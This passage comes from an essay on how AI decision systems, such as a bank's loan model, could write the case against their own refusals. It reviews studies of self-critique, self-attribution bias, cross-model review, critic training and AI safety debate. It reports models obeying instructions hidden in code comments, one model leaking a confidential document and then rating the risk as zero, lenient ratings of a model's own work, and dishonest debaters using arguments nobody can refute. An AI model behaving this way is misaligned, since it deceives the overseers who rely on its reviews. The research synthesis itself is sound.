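Only the wrong record leads straight to approval, because the bank's own model approves the applicant once the bank corrects it. Freiesleben and colleagues also count disagreement among models as evidence that can warrant reversal, but their bound isn't enough to justify reversing her refusal. A rule that reversed every refusal with an estimate of 0.40 would approve people whom most of the models reject. It seems better to use the estimate to send such cases to a person. The rent record needs a reviewer's judgement, but if the bank has rent records for past borrowers, it could measure how well they predict repayment and use that figure instead.

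To be binding, a criterion must rest on a finding that an outsider can check. "If further information shows the applicant to be more reliable" would leave the decision to the reviewer. The criterion should also name the version of the model, since an update between refusal and appeal could change 0.74 to 0.69. It should define "removing" the default, because a model may treat an empty field differently from one that records no defaults. The promise of approval holds only while the rest of the file stays the same. If the check on the default turns up another unpaid debt that really is hers, the bank will need a new estimate.

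### Criteria that a language model writes

The bank's model returns a number, so software can rerun it in moments. A language model that makes decisions can also be asked what would have changed its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested how far to trust the reply. Seven models judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house was worth more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each case had only two to four features, so the researchers could give the model every possible combination and find the smallest change that would actually flip its decision.

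When the researchers asked for any change that would flip the decision, the models nearly always named one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. To push a house above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave it the maximum size and number of rooms and floors in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would flip the decision, the models often suggested changes too small to flip it. On the income task, the average share of suggestions that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Unstable decisions don't explain the failures. In a check on Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of the failed suggestions still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question.

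A condition for reversal that is too strict or too lenient would hurt an appellant. If it is too strict, it might require proof of a $200,000 income when $60,000 would have been enough, and people with good cases would give up. If it is too lenient, an appellant could gather the required proof and still be refused, unless the institution honours its promise to reverse the decision anyway.

These models are now old, and *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* gives some reason to expect improvement. In that study, each doubling of model size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the share of edits that flipped the model's own decision. But the study did not check whether a smaller edit would have been enough, and Mayne, Kearns and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its success at naming the smallest change.

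The remedy is to test each criterion before anyone relies on it. The test should run in a fresh session, since a model that can see its earlier answer may stick to it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this kind of testing. It edits a prompt, collects a new batch of responses, and measures how often the behaviour changes. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An investigation with 5 to 15 such experiments cost roughly $1 to $2.

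The researchers also trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, and the skill carried over to kinds of prompts not included in the training. Such training might help a model propose better criteria, but it can't replace the test because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone with access to the model can make the edit and check how the model responds. Their work concerns chatbot behaviour in general, not decisions about applicants, but the method would be easy to apply to a loan file.

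### Questions from the applicant

A bank can test only the changes it thinks of. Huang and Grote would also let decision subjects ask the model a limited number of what-if questions about changes they choose. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar access so that people can see how correcting a fact would affect the decision.

Huang and Grote's main example is Kyle Behm, a real job applicant with bipolar disorder who was rejected after taking personality tests. By asking several questions, he could find out whether a better test score would have got him an interview, and then whether a different race would have. If the employer chose the explanation instead, it might tell him that a PhD would have secured the job, which could be true but useless to him. To make a case, Behm would also have to show that his illness caused the low score and had little bearing on the work. Reports from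 his earlier jobs would help him show this.

The number of questions has to be limited because every answer reveals something about the model. With enough answers, an outsider could reconstruct it or infer private information. Knowing how the model decides also helps people game it, and Huang and Grote expect people who already have advantages to benefit most. When only a few questions are allowed, they suggest either testing the most likely suspicions first or spreading the questions over different areas, such as finances and demographics.

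Our applicant might ask whether a different postcode or a different age would have changed the result. She should not use a question on the default, because her opposing case already includes the new estimate of 0.74, or on her rent, which the model does not use.

However, she may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare this to visiting a doctor about a headache, where patients know their habits but not which of them matter. They would therefore provide case workers who have legal and statistical knowledge, which they admit would be expensive. An opposing case could give her some of the same help at lower cost by listing the entries that influenced the decision most. Because the bank's own system writes that list, the applicant should remain free to ask about anything else. Huang and Grote report no trial of their proposal.

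### Agreeing on the test beforehand

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree what each result would mean before they see the evidence. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, Kahneman traces the idea to a dispute with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. He got her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory, then ran the experiment. It came out as he had predicted, but within minutes she had a plausible account of why the result fitted her view. When his theory later failed a test she had designed, he also found a way to explain the result.

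Once people know an experiment's result is unwelcome, they can work backwards to a small amendment that reconciles it with their theory, though they would have found it hard to think of one beforehand. Kahneman calls this a gain of 15 IQ points. People then sincerely conclude that the test never proved anything.

The rules of these projects are meant to limit such escapes. According to slides published by the American Society for Nutrition (2022), the opponents must design fair methods together, commit to conditions under which their claims would be false, and publish whatever they find. A neutral third party usually runs the experiment and analyses the data, as the researcher Lucia Melloni explains in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *how adversarial collaboration makes better science better scientists*. Kahneman added further rules after a difficult project with Ralph Hertwig, in which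 the psychologist Barbara Mellers served as arbiter. Under these rules, the arbiter records each side's predictions. Both sides accept beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may then propose one more experiment.

Clear victories are rare when researchers run experiments with their opponents. All three of Kahneman's experimental collaborations gave messy results, and both sides made some wrong predictions. One tested whether old people's regrets about things they never did are intense or wistful. Most were wistful, but some were intense. Kahneman came to think such outcomes desirable, because researchers tend to choose experiments that will support their views, and an opponent pushes for ones that might contradict them.

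Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody thought the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough. Still, most rated the work above their other research, none rated it below, and 27 would do it again. These figures probably overstate the method's success, because they rely on the scholars' own accounts and leave out people who gave up, since everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project.

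### When one system writes both sides

None of these projects involved AI. In an opposing case, unlike in those projects, the same system makes the decision, writes the objections to it, and sets the conditions for reversing it.

The bank can likewise record its criteria before the applicant replies, so that it can't later invent a reason why the default never mattered much. This protection may be even more necessary with language models than with psychologists, because a model that can use the same debt-to-income ratio to support either decision, as Claude Sonnet 4 did, could explain away almost any new document. The system that refused the loan should therefore not decide whether the applicant has met the criteria. A reviewer can decide that instead, or, for the default, a simple identity check can settle it.

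An opponent's influence on the choice of test is much harder to reproduce. Asking one model to argue for the applicant as well presents her side, but the model draws on the same training and the same file in both roles. If the file contains nothing about rent, nothing in particular would prompt the model to raise it in either role. No one objects when a criterion is too strict, because the applicant, who has the motive and the outside knowledge to object, sees the criteria only after the bank has fixed them.

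A bank could bring in some opposition earlier by negotiating standard criteria for common reasons for refusal with consumer groups, before any particular applicant is involved. A different model or an outside body could write the criteria for individual cases and run the new estimates, much as neutral laboratories run experiments for rival theorists. A separate model may share many of the first one's blind spots, so it would not fully replace a person with something at stake.

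An appeal does have one advantage over a scientific dispute, because a reviewer with the power to order approval could enforce a reversal criterion even if the bank's staff still thought the refusal was right. By contrast, Kahneman predicts that theorists in a set of large projects on consciousness will break their promise to take unwelcome results seriously, and nothing compels them to keep it.

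Criteria written in advance will also miss things, so meeting one should be enough for reversal but never required. Kahneman's second round is a possible model for handling the gaps. After reading the bank's criteria, our applicant could propose one of her own, for example that having no more than two late rent payments in five years should outweigh the shortfall in her estimate. The reviewer would decide whether that test is fair before opening her bank statements.

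## How well models find faults in their own work

An applicant can propose criteria that the bank overlooked, but how much the bank overlooks depends on how well its system finds faults in its own decisions. Even a system with no reason to hide faults may lack the ability to find them. Experiments on this ability cover only the part of the proposal that involves searching for faults, and they use summaries, computer programs and other written work rather than decisions about applicants.

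### Critiques that help people

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the right criticism was that the kingdom is in a video game. People found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could draw on up to eight criticisms from the best model than when they worked alone. For summaries that the model itself had written, this help raised the share in which people found a flaw from 54% to 78%.

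To check whether a model's help led readers to real flaws and not just to more bad objections, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Readers found that flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The people who planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest. Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. But people still wrote helpful criticisms more often than the best model did.

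Noticing that an answer is flawed and stating the flaw are different abilities. To compare them, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question, then tried two methods of picking the better answer. In the first, the model scored how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the second, it wrote a criticism of each answer, and the answer with the less serious valid criticism won. If scoring leads to better choices than criticism does, the model is detecting flaws it doesn't put into words.

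That happened with summaries and with a logic puzzle. The criticisms did better with addition and reading comprehension, perhaps partly because the method gave them a slight advantage by checking whether each one was valid. The gap did not clearly close as models got larger. Unstated flaws may not explain all of it, since a score can also reflect clues such as a writing style associated with poor summaries. Still, a bank could record such a score next to each opposing case, because a high chance of error alongside weak objections would suggest that the case leaves something out.

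### CriticGPT and its invented bugs

Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model in OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to criticise code that ChatGPT had written, rather than summaries. In one test, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code, and CriticGPT caught substantially more of them than contractors paid to review it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On errors that ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

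CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by favouring longer or shorter critiques, though they did not know which setting was best. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted some of its points. Together, the contractors and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. For our loan applicant, ten objections are more likely than three to include the namesake's default, but each unfounded one could send her looking for a document that can't help.

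McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person read the critique. That person marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases and did not confirm a serious problem in the rest. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor marks to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison slightly favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

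### The faults that remain

CriticGPT was trained separately and read the code as someone else's. Later work on models that review themselves is less encouraging. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model that gave the answer. When an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, self-critique cannot identify the missing information. This limits the missing evidence that an opposing case can point to. The bank's model, for example, cannot find out whose default it is by examining its own work.

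More capable models also struggle to correct their own errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) recounts that Li (2026) split self-correction into detecting, locating and correcting an error. Weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger models did, because the errors that strong models still make are harder to correct.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 medium and hard problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of drafts without running the code and submitted a final version. The table shows the share of programs that passed the tests.

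| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 repaired, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 repaired, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 repaired, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 repaired, 6 broken) |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failures. Claude had failed only ten problems, and each reviewer repaired three of them. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already done most of its checking while writing, since it spent 86 seconds per problem and GPT-5.5 spent 39. At least one repair required no insight, because Claude only removed formatting marks that had kept the test from reading the program.

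The reviewers also broke working programs. Xiang and colleagues point out that every reviewer had to submit a complete program, with no separate step for deciding whether to make changes, and this may have encouraged needless rewriting. A system that writes opposing cases must likewise object to every decision, including the sound ones. But a bad objection does less damage than a bad rewrite, because it changes nothing unless a reviewer accepts it.

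### Judging an action in the same conversation

The cheapest way to get an opposing case from a language model is to ask for one straight after the decision, in the same conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured what this convenience costs. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on tasks such as fixing software and handling email. A model took an action and then rated how correct or how risky it was, in one of three arrangements:

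- In a fresh context, the action appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation.
- In the previous-turn arrangement, the action appeared as the model's own last reply, and the user then asked for a rating.
- In the same-turn arrangement, the model produced the action and the rating in a single reply.

For software, the actions were patches, or changes to a program meant to fix a reported problem. Tests showed which patches worked, so the researchers could measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. Their measure was the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half:

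AUROC = P(r₊ > r₋) + ½ P(r₊ = r₋)

where r₊ is the rating of the passing patch and r₋ that of the failing one. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. If two passing patches score 9 and 7 and two failing ones score 8 and 3, the passing patch wins three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn arrangement and 0.89 in the same-turn arrangement. Given a passing and a failing patch, it rated the failing one higher about 1 time in 100 in a fresh context and about 11 times in 100 when it rated the patch in the same reply. Raising every rating by the same amount would not change the AUROC, so the fall means that the model became more generous to failing patches, which a search for faults is meant to catch, than to passing ones.

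The other tasks produced some extreme cases. In one task, the researchers hid harmful instructions in a program's comments and kept the patches in which the model obeyed them. Models were up to five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as their own work. In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Large shifts towards harsher ratings were five to ten times rarer. Letting models reason more made no consistent difference.

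Khullar and colleagues found the bias in all ten models on some tasks, but none of the conversations was long. The researchers could say little about how large the bias would be after hours of work, or when a model does something seriously wrong of its own accord.

### Why "you wrote this" has little effect

Khullar and colleagues tested whether models go easier on work they are told is their own. They had models rate insecure patches in a fresh context and changed only the stated author. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named that model, another model or nobody.

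Khullar and colleagues also tried the reverse, inserting another model's patch into the conversation as the rating model's own last reply. On software tasks, the bias mostly disappeared. Claude Sonnet 4 kept an AUROC of 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches this way. On these tasks, the bias seems to arise only when the model really produced the patch and the patch appears in the conversation as its own reply. Telling a model in a new conversation that it wrote the patch only claims authorship. The researchers suspect that models recognise their own answers and that having given an answer acts as a commitment, but they have not identified the mechanism.

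This makes the problem easy to miss. A bank might test its model's self-review on a fixed set of past decisions made by staff or by an older system. The model could do very well on those and still be lenient about its own refusals.

Labels matter somewhat more where no answer is clearly right. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, pick story elements from a shared list and then score one another's selections. Labeling a selection as the judge's own instead of another model's raised its score by 0.43 on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. In a follow-up with research proposals, the same change of label raised overall scores by 0.2 on a ten-point scale and lowered feasibility scores by 0.1. These effects are real but small, so they conflict less with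 Khullar and colleagues' findings than they first appear to.

Chae and colleagues also found that simple comparisons overstate how much models favour their own work. Without labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above the others', but nearly all the other judges also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Models' average preference for their own work fell to 0.003 points once the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

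### When someone else has found the fault

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no favouritism by models towards their own drafts, even in the conversation where they wrote them. They used instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in capital letters. When a draft broke an instruction, they offered one small edit that the program had confirmed as a fix. The model that wrote the draft decided in its original conversation whether to accept the edit, and a model from a different family decided in a new one. Over 85 drafts, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the edits and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so the test did not detect any greater reluctance in models to accept fixes to their own drafts.

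Both results can be true because the tasks differ. A model that rates its own patch has to find the fault, whereas Guey and Bougault had already found it and supplied the fix. The model only had to agree that some text was not in capitals, which left little room to favor its own work. The comparisons also differ. Khullar and colleagues compared each model with itself in a new conversation, while Guey and Bougault compared it with other models, which rejected 9% to 44% of the edits depending on whose drafts they saw. If the other models reject many edits, a model that is reluctant to change its own draft can still seem open to correction. The test also used mid-tier models and was too small to rule out effects below about 13 points.

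If the difference in tasks explains the different results, a model that refused our applicant might respond fairly to proof that the default is not hers, yet be poor at raising that possibility unprompted. An opposing case consists mainly of unprompted objections, so the result from Khullar and colleagues is more relevant.

### A second model

A model that reviews its work in a fresh conversation is no longer committed to its answer, but it still has the same blind spots. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether a reviewer from another developer finds what the first model misses. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, and five errors were planted in each in separate sessions, for a total of 150. Claude reviewed them in four ways, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed them in two ways each. Each of these ten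 conditions had 90 sessions, for a total of 900.

Two fresh reviews by Claude together matched 64 of the planted errors, or 42.7%. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 matched 85, or 56.7%. Of those 85, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. GPT-5.4 alone matched as many errors as two Claude reviews, so much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on 145 of the errors. The mixed pair matched 82 and the GPT-5.4 pair 76, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weak outside reviewer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

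The data have serious weaknesses, most of which Song reports. The 360 Claude sessions survive only as transcripts, without the raw output. In one run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files, so Song excluded that run and treats the others as unverified. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors and gave credit for pointing to the right line, even if the explanation was wrong. Nobody checked the matches by hand. In the first run, 20 of Claude's 30 fresh reviews were in English while the descriptions of the errors were in Korean, so the program may have given Claude too little credit. The headline figures also come from the top of the range. Across runs, mixed pairs matched 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and Claude-only pairs matched 30.0% to 42.7%. When Song made a similar comparison with public data from another benchmark, the mixed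 pair gained only 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Song's results give little support to the idea that models review their work better in a fresh context. Claude's F1 score, which combines errors found with false alarms avoided, was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original conversation, not a significant difference. This may be because the errors were planted in separate sessions, so Claude had not made them in the conversation where it reviewed them. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias fades in that situation. Asking Claude to look again in the same conversation lowered its score to 21.7%, significantly below its score in a new session.

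Every reviewer had trouble finding omissions. GPT-5.4 found 58% of the planted factual errors when it could see the original request, but only 21% of the missing functions. Claude found 19% of those functions. If this carries over to decisions about people, models will be better at spotting contradictions in a file than at noticing missing information, though an opposing case needs both.

### Where to write the opposing case

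Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads each application and decides. The evidence favours asking for the opposing case in a new conversation rather than in a follow-up question after the refusal. Khullar and colleagues found larger effects on mistakes the models had really made, and these outweigh the small difference Song found. A new conversation requires modest extra processing, mainly to read the file a second time.

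The new conversation should contain the applicant's file, the lending rules and the decision, but probably not the first model's explanation. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether a computer-using agent has finished its task. They relied far more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so they tended to miss failures when the agent claimed success. A persuasive explanation of a refusal could mislead a critic in the same way. However, a critic can't rebut an explanation it has never seen. The bank could have the critic list faults from the file alone, then show it the explanation and ask for further objections, though this order is untested.

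Instructions can also make a critic too ready to find fault. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an experiment that gave model judges a hint that an agent had done badly or well. On four of five sets of tasks, hints of failure overturned correct verdicts more often than hints of success did, in one set by 53% to 14%. Telling a critic to argue that a refusal was wrong may have a similar effect. That is acceptable in a document meant to be one-sided, but the bank should not treat the document as the critic's verdict on the refusal.

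One reason to have the deciding model write the case is that it may explain more accurately what drove the refusal. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that a model's own explanations predict its behaviour better than other models' explanations do. Another model may miss different faults, but it should be at least as capable as the deciding model. GPT-5.5 made Claude's programs worse, and a cheap outside critic could likewise fill an opposing case with false objections. If the bank can afford two critics, it is reasonable to use the deciding model and another model, though Song's data do not show that this works better than using the stronger model twice.

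Combining two lists of objections will bring in more unfounded ones, so someone has to edit the result, as contractors did with CriticGPT's drafts. An editor at the bank can remove objections that the file plainly contradicts, such as a claim that the bank ignored income it actually counted. The editor should leave in any question that only the applicant can answer, including whose default it is.

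## Training one model to attack its own answers

An editor would have less to delete if training taught the critic which objections are worth making. But training needs a score, and hardly any decision comes with a list of its faults. So several research groups give the critique to a model that revises the answer, then score the revision.

### Scoring the revision

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, did this for computer programs. Their system, CTRL, pairs a generator that never changes with a critic that improves through training. The generator writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the generator writes a second version with the comments in view. The critic scores 1 if the second version passes every test and 0 if it fails any. It writes several critiques of each draft, and the training algorithm compares them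 with one another:

A = (R − μ) / σ

Here R is one critique's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. A replaces Ψ in the earlier training formula, so a positive value makes similar critiques more likely. If one critique in four leads to a working program, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for that critique and −0.58 for each of the other three. When all four succeed or all four fail, the critic learns nothing from the draft.

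The table shows results on a set of hard competition problems. The critic and generator started as copies of the same model, so the setup is close to self-critique. All figures are shares of the whole set.

| Feedback | Programs that pass | Failures repaired | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained critic | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| CTRL, one round | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
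| CTRL, three rounds | 15.15% | 8.12% | 0.85% |

Before training, the critic's comments led the generator to break nearly a quarter of its working programs. After training, one round of comments led it to break about one in nine.

A critic can earn this kind of reward without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones, as Xi, Huang and colleagues found in *Critique-RL* (2025). They trained critics on mathematics problems with three versions of the reward. The first scored whether the revised answer was right. The second subtracted the original answer's score, which shifts the reward for every critique of that answer by the same amount. As expected, these two gave similar results: the critics protected right answers but fixed few wrong ones. The third version gave 1.0 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for leaving a right answer right, and nothing if the revised answer was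 wrong. Critics trained this way fixed more wrong answers but kept turning right answers into wrong ones.

The remedy is to train the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic is rewarded only for correctly judging whether the original answer is right. In the second, it is also rewarded for a good revision, while the reward for its verdict has a weight of 0.2 and a penalty discourages it from drifting away from what it learned in the first stage. On one set of mathematics problems, a small model got 45.7% right without a critic, 53.9% with a critic trained by CTRL's method and 58.4% with the two-stage critic. The CTRL critic judged 71.4% of answers correctly, and the two-stage critic judged 85.2% correctly. On a set of multiple-choice problems, the two-stage critic raised accuracy by only 2.4 points compared with using no critic.

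Other designs change what the model is rewarded for. In *MADA-RL* (2026), the critic reads several models' answers and gives its own. The main part of its reward is twice the difference between its own correctness (1 or 0) and the models' average accuracy. A correct critic therefore gets 1.5 from this part when a quarter of the models were right, but 0.5 when three quarters were. *ReCrit* (2026) trains the model that revises its answer. That model receives opposing, neutral or supportive feedback at random, and its reward depends on whether it kept a right answer, lost one, corrected a wrong one or left it wrong. A bank could use a similar method to train a reviewing model to withstand bad objections.

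All these rewards need a known right answer. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, replaced it with preferences so that they could also train critics for conversation and summaries. Their "critique utility" is the chance that a revision based on the critique is better than the original:

CU(c) = P(revision preferred to original, given critique c)

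To estimate a critique's utility, a model writes five revisions and a model judge compares each with the original twice, once in each order. A win for the revision counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5, so six wins, two ties and two losses give a utility of 0.7. On summaries, this training raised one small critic's utility from 63% to 77%, as measured by GPT-4. Training the same critic on a judge's preferences between the critiques themselves reached only 70%. Judges seem to recognise a better summary more easily than a better critique of one.

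### Repairing an answer and opposing it

Suppose a bank trained a critic in this way on its own refusals, with a second model revising each decision. If a refusal is sound, the critic does best by not challenging it. But an opposing case has to present the applicant's strongest arguments even when the refusal is sound.

The reward would also undervalue the most useful sentence in our applicant's opposing case, the advice to check that the default is hers. The revising model can't check that. It will probably leave the refusal in place, so the critic gets no reward for the suggestion, or it will assume the default isn't hers and approve her for a bad reason. The same problem applies to her rent, which is not in the file.

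Some critiques could earn the reward without helping a reviewer. "Approve this application" would earn the full reward if the revising model obeyed and approval was the right answer. But a reviewer needs a reason to reverse the decision, and will usually read the critique alongside the bank's defence of the refusal. The revising model is given no such defence, and in most of these experiments its task is to use the critique. Training a critic for a sceptical reader therefore requires someone to argue against its critiques.

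### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum training game with two debaters and a human judge. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth and look for details that its opponent has missed.

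"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate leaves out other considerations, such as beaches and the weather in February. A full answer would be a huge tree of points and replies, but a debate follows a single branch. If both sides always choose their best move, the result of that branch represents the whole tree, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about who is better.

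Irving and colleagues make this precise by replacing the human with a judge H that can perform only quick calculations. In a debate with two moves, the first debater wins on question q if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

which means that there is an opening x that the judge accepts whatever reply y the opponent makes. Every extra move adds another layer. If the number of moves can grow in step with the size of the question, perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who merely checks proposed answers covers only NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify.

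Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. One debater states how many primes there are below a million and how many fall in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, and say that each setting must be tested to see whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Their experiment used images of handwritten digits, and debaters who revealed six pixels between them raised a simple judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

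One of their sample questions is whether to interview a job applicant called Eve, given her CV and links to her past work, so the game was meant to cover decisions about people from the start. However, it assumes that the evidence shown to the judge can't be false. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Similarly, two models with the same file on our applicant couldn't settle whose default it lists, however long they argued.

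The debate also happens only during training. Afterward, the system just gives its answer, so Eve would receive a decision without any of the arguments.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

When people played the game, the central claim often failed to hold because dishonest debaters found arguments that their opponents couldn't refute. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano) describes debates about physics problems in which one side defended a false answer with a long chain of plausible steps. Both sides knew that the conclusion was wrong and that the argument contained a mistake, but neither could find it. The honest side could only say that each step had a small chance of being wrong.

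They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater picks some number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number.

Such chains are not hard to build. The debater supports the answer with a claim that would be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. Before long, the debater is either defending a true claim or has several useful false ones to build on. The judge can't dismiss all long chains, because honest arguments about hard questions are often just as long, and a dishonest opponent can claim that those contain a mistake somewhere too. If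 a benefit refusal rests on a hundred small interpretations of a medical file, the claimant could likewise be sure that the result is wrong but unable to say where the mistake is.

One way to avoid this problem is to stop breaking arguments into ever smaller parts as the debate goes on. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), debaters instead have to write out a complete argument that a person could check. This gives up a large advantage of the original game, in which debaters could focus on the disputed part and leave the rest of the argument unwritten.

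### The prover and the estimator

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short debates and change what the opponent has to do. The prover gives an answer and breaks it down into smaller claims. The estimator does not have to find the false one. It only states how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then chooses a claim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and the debate continues with that claim. In the last round a human judge settles the matter, and the prover receives

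s × (o − p)

where p is the estimate, o is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if not, and s is +1 if the prover called the estimate too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In earlier rounds, the protocol compares an estimate with those that the estimator gives for its parts, instead of with the judge's ruling.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 0.9 chance of being true. The prover picks one and says the estimate is too low. Nine times out of ten the claim is true and the prover gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9. The prover's average gain is zero, so it no longer benefits from making an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

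Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy the prover uses, some estimator can limit the prover's average payoff to an amount proportional to how often its answers are right, plus a small error. This estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but not vastly more if each round involves only a few claims. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator, but only under two assumptions.

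The first assumption is that the prover can answer every smaller question that might come up. The second is stability, which limits how much small errors can affect the conclusion. If each supporting claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. If 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, ten of those 40 would have to be worthless before the majority disappeared. That is a quarter of them, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs 20 claims all to be true has a ρ of 20, because if each claim had a 5% chance of being wrong and the errors never coincided, one of the 20 would always be wrong.

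This matters for eligibility rules. If a claimant fails exactly one of 20 conditions, only a mistake about that condition can overturn the refusal, so ρ is 1. Approval requires all 20 conditions to hold, so ρ is 20. The protocol rejects arguments that are too unstable, even correct ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, but if an agency trained a system this way, the training might reward correct refusals more reliably than correct approvals.

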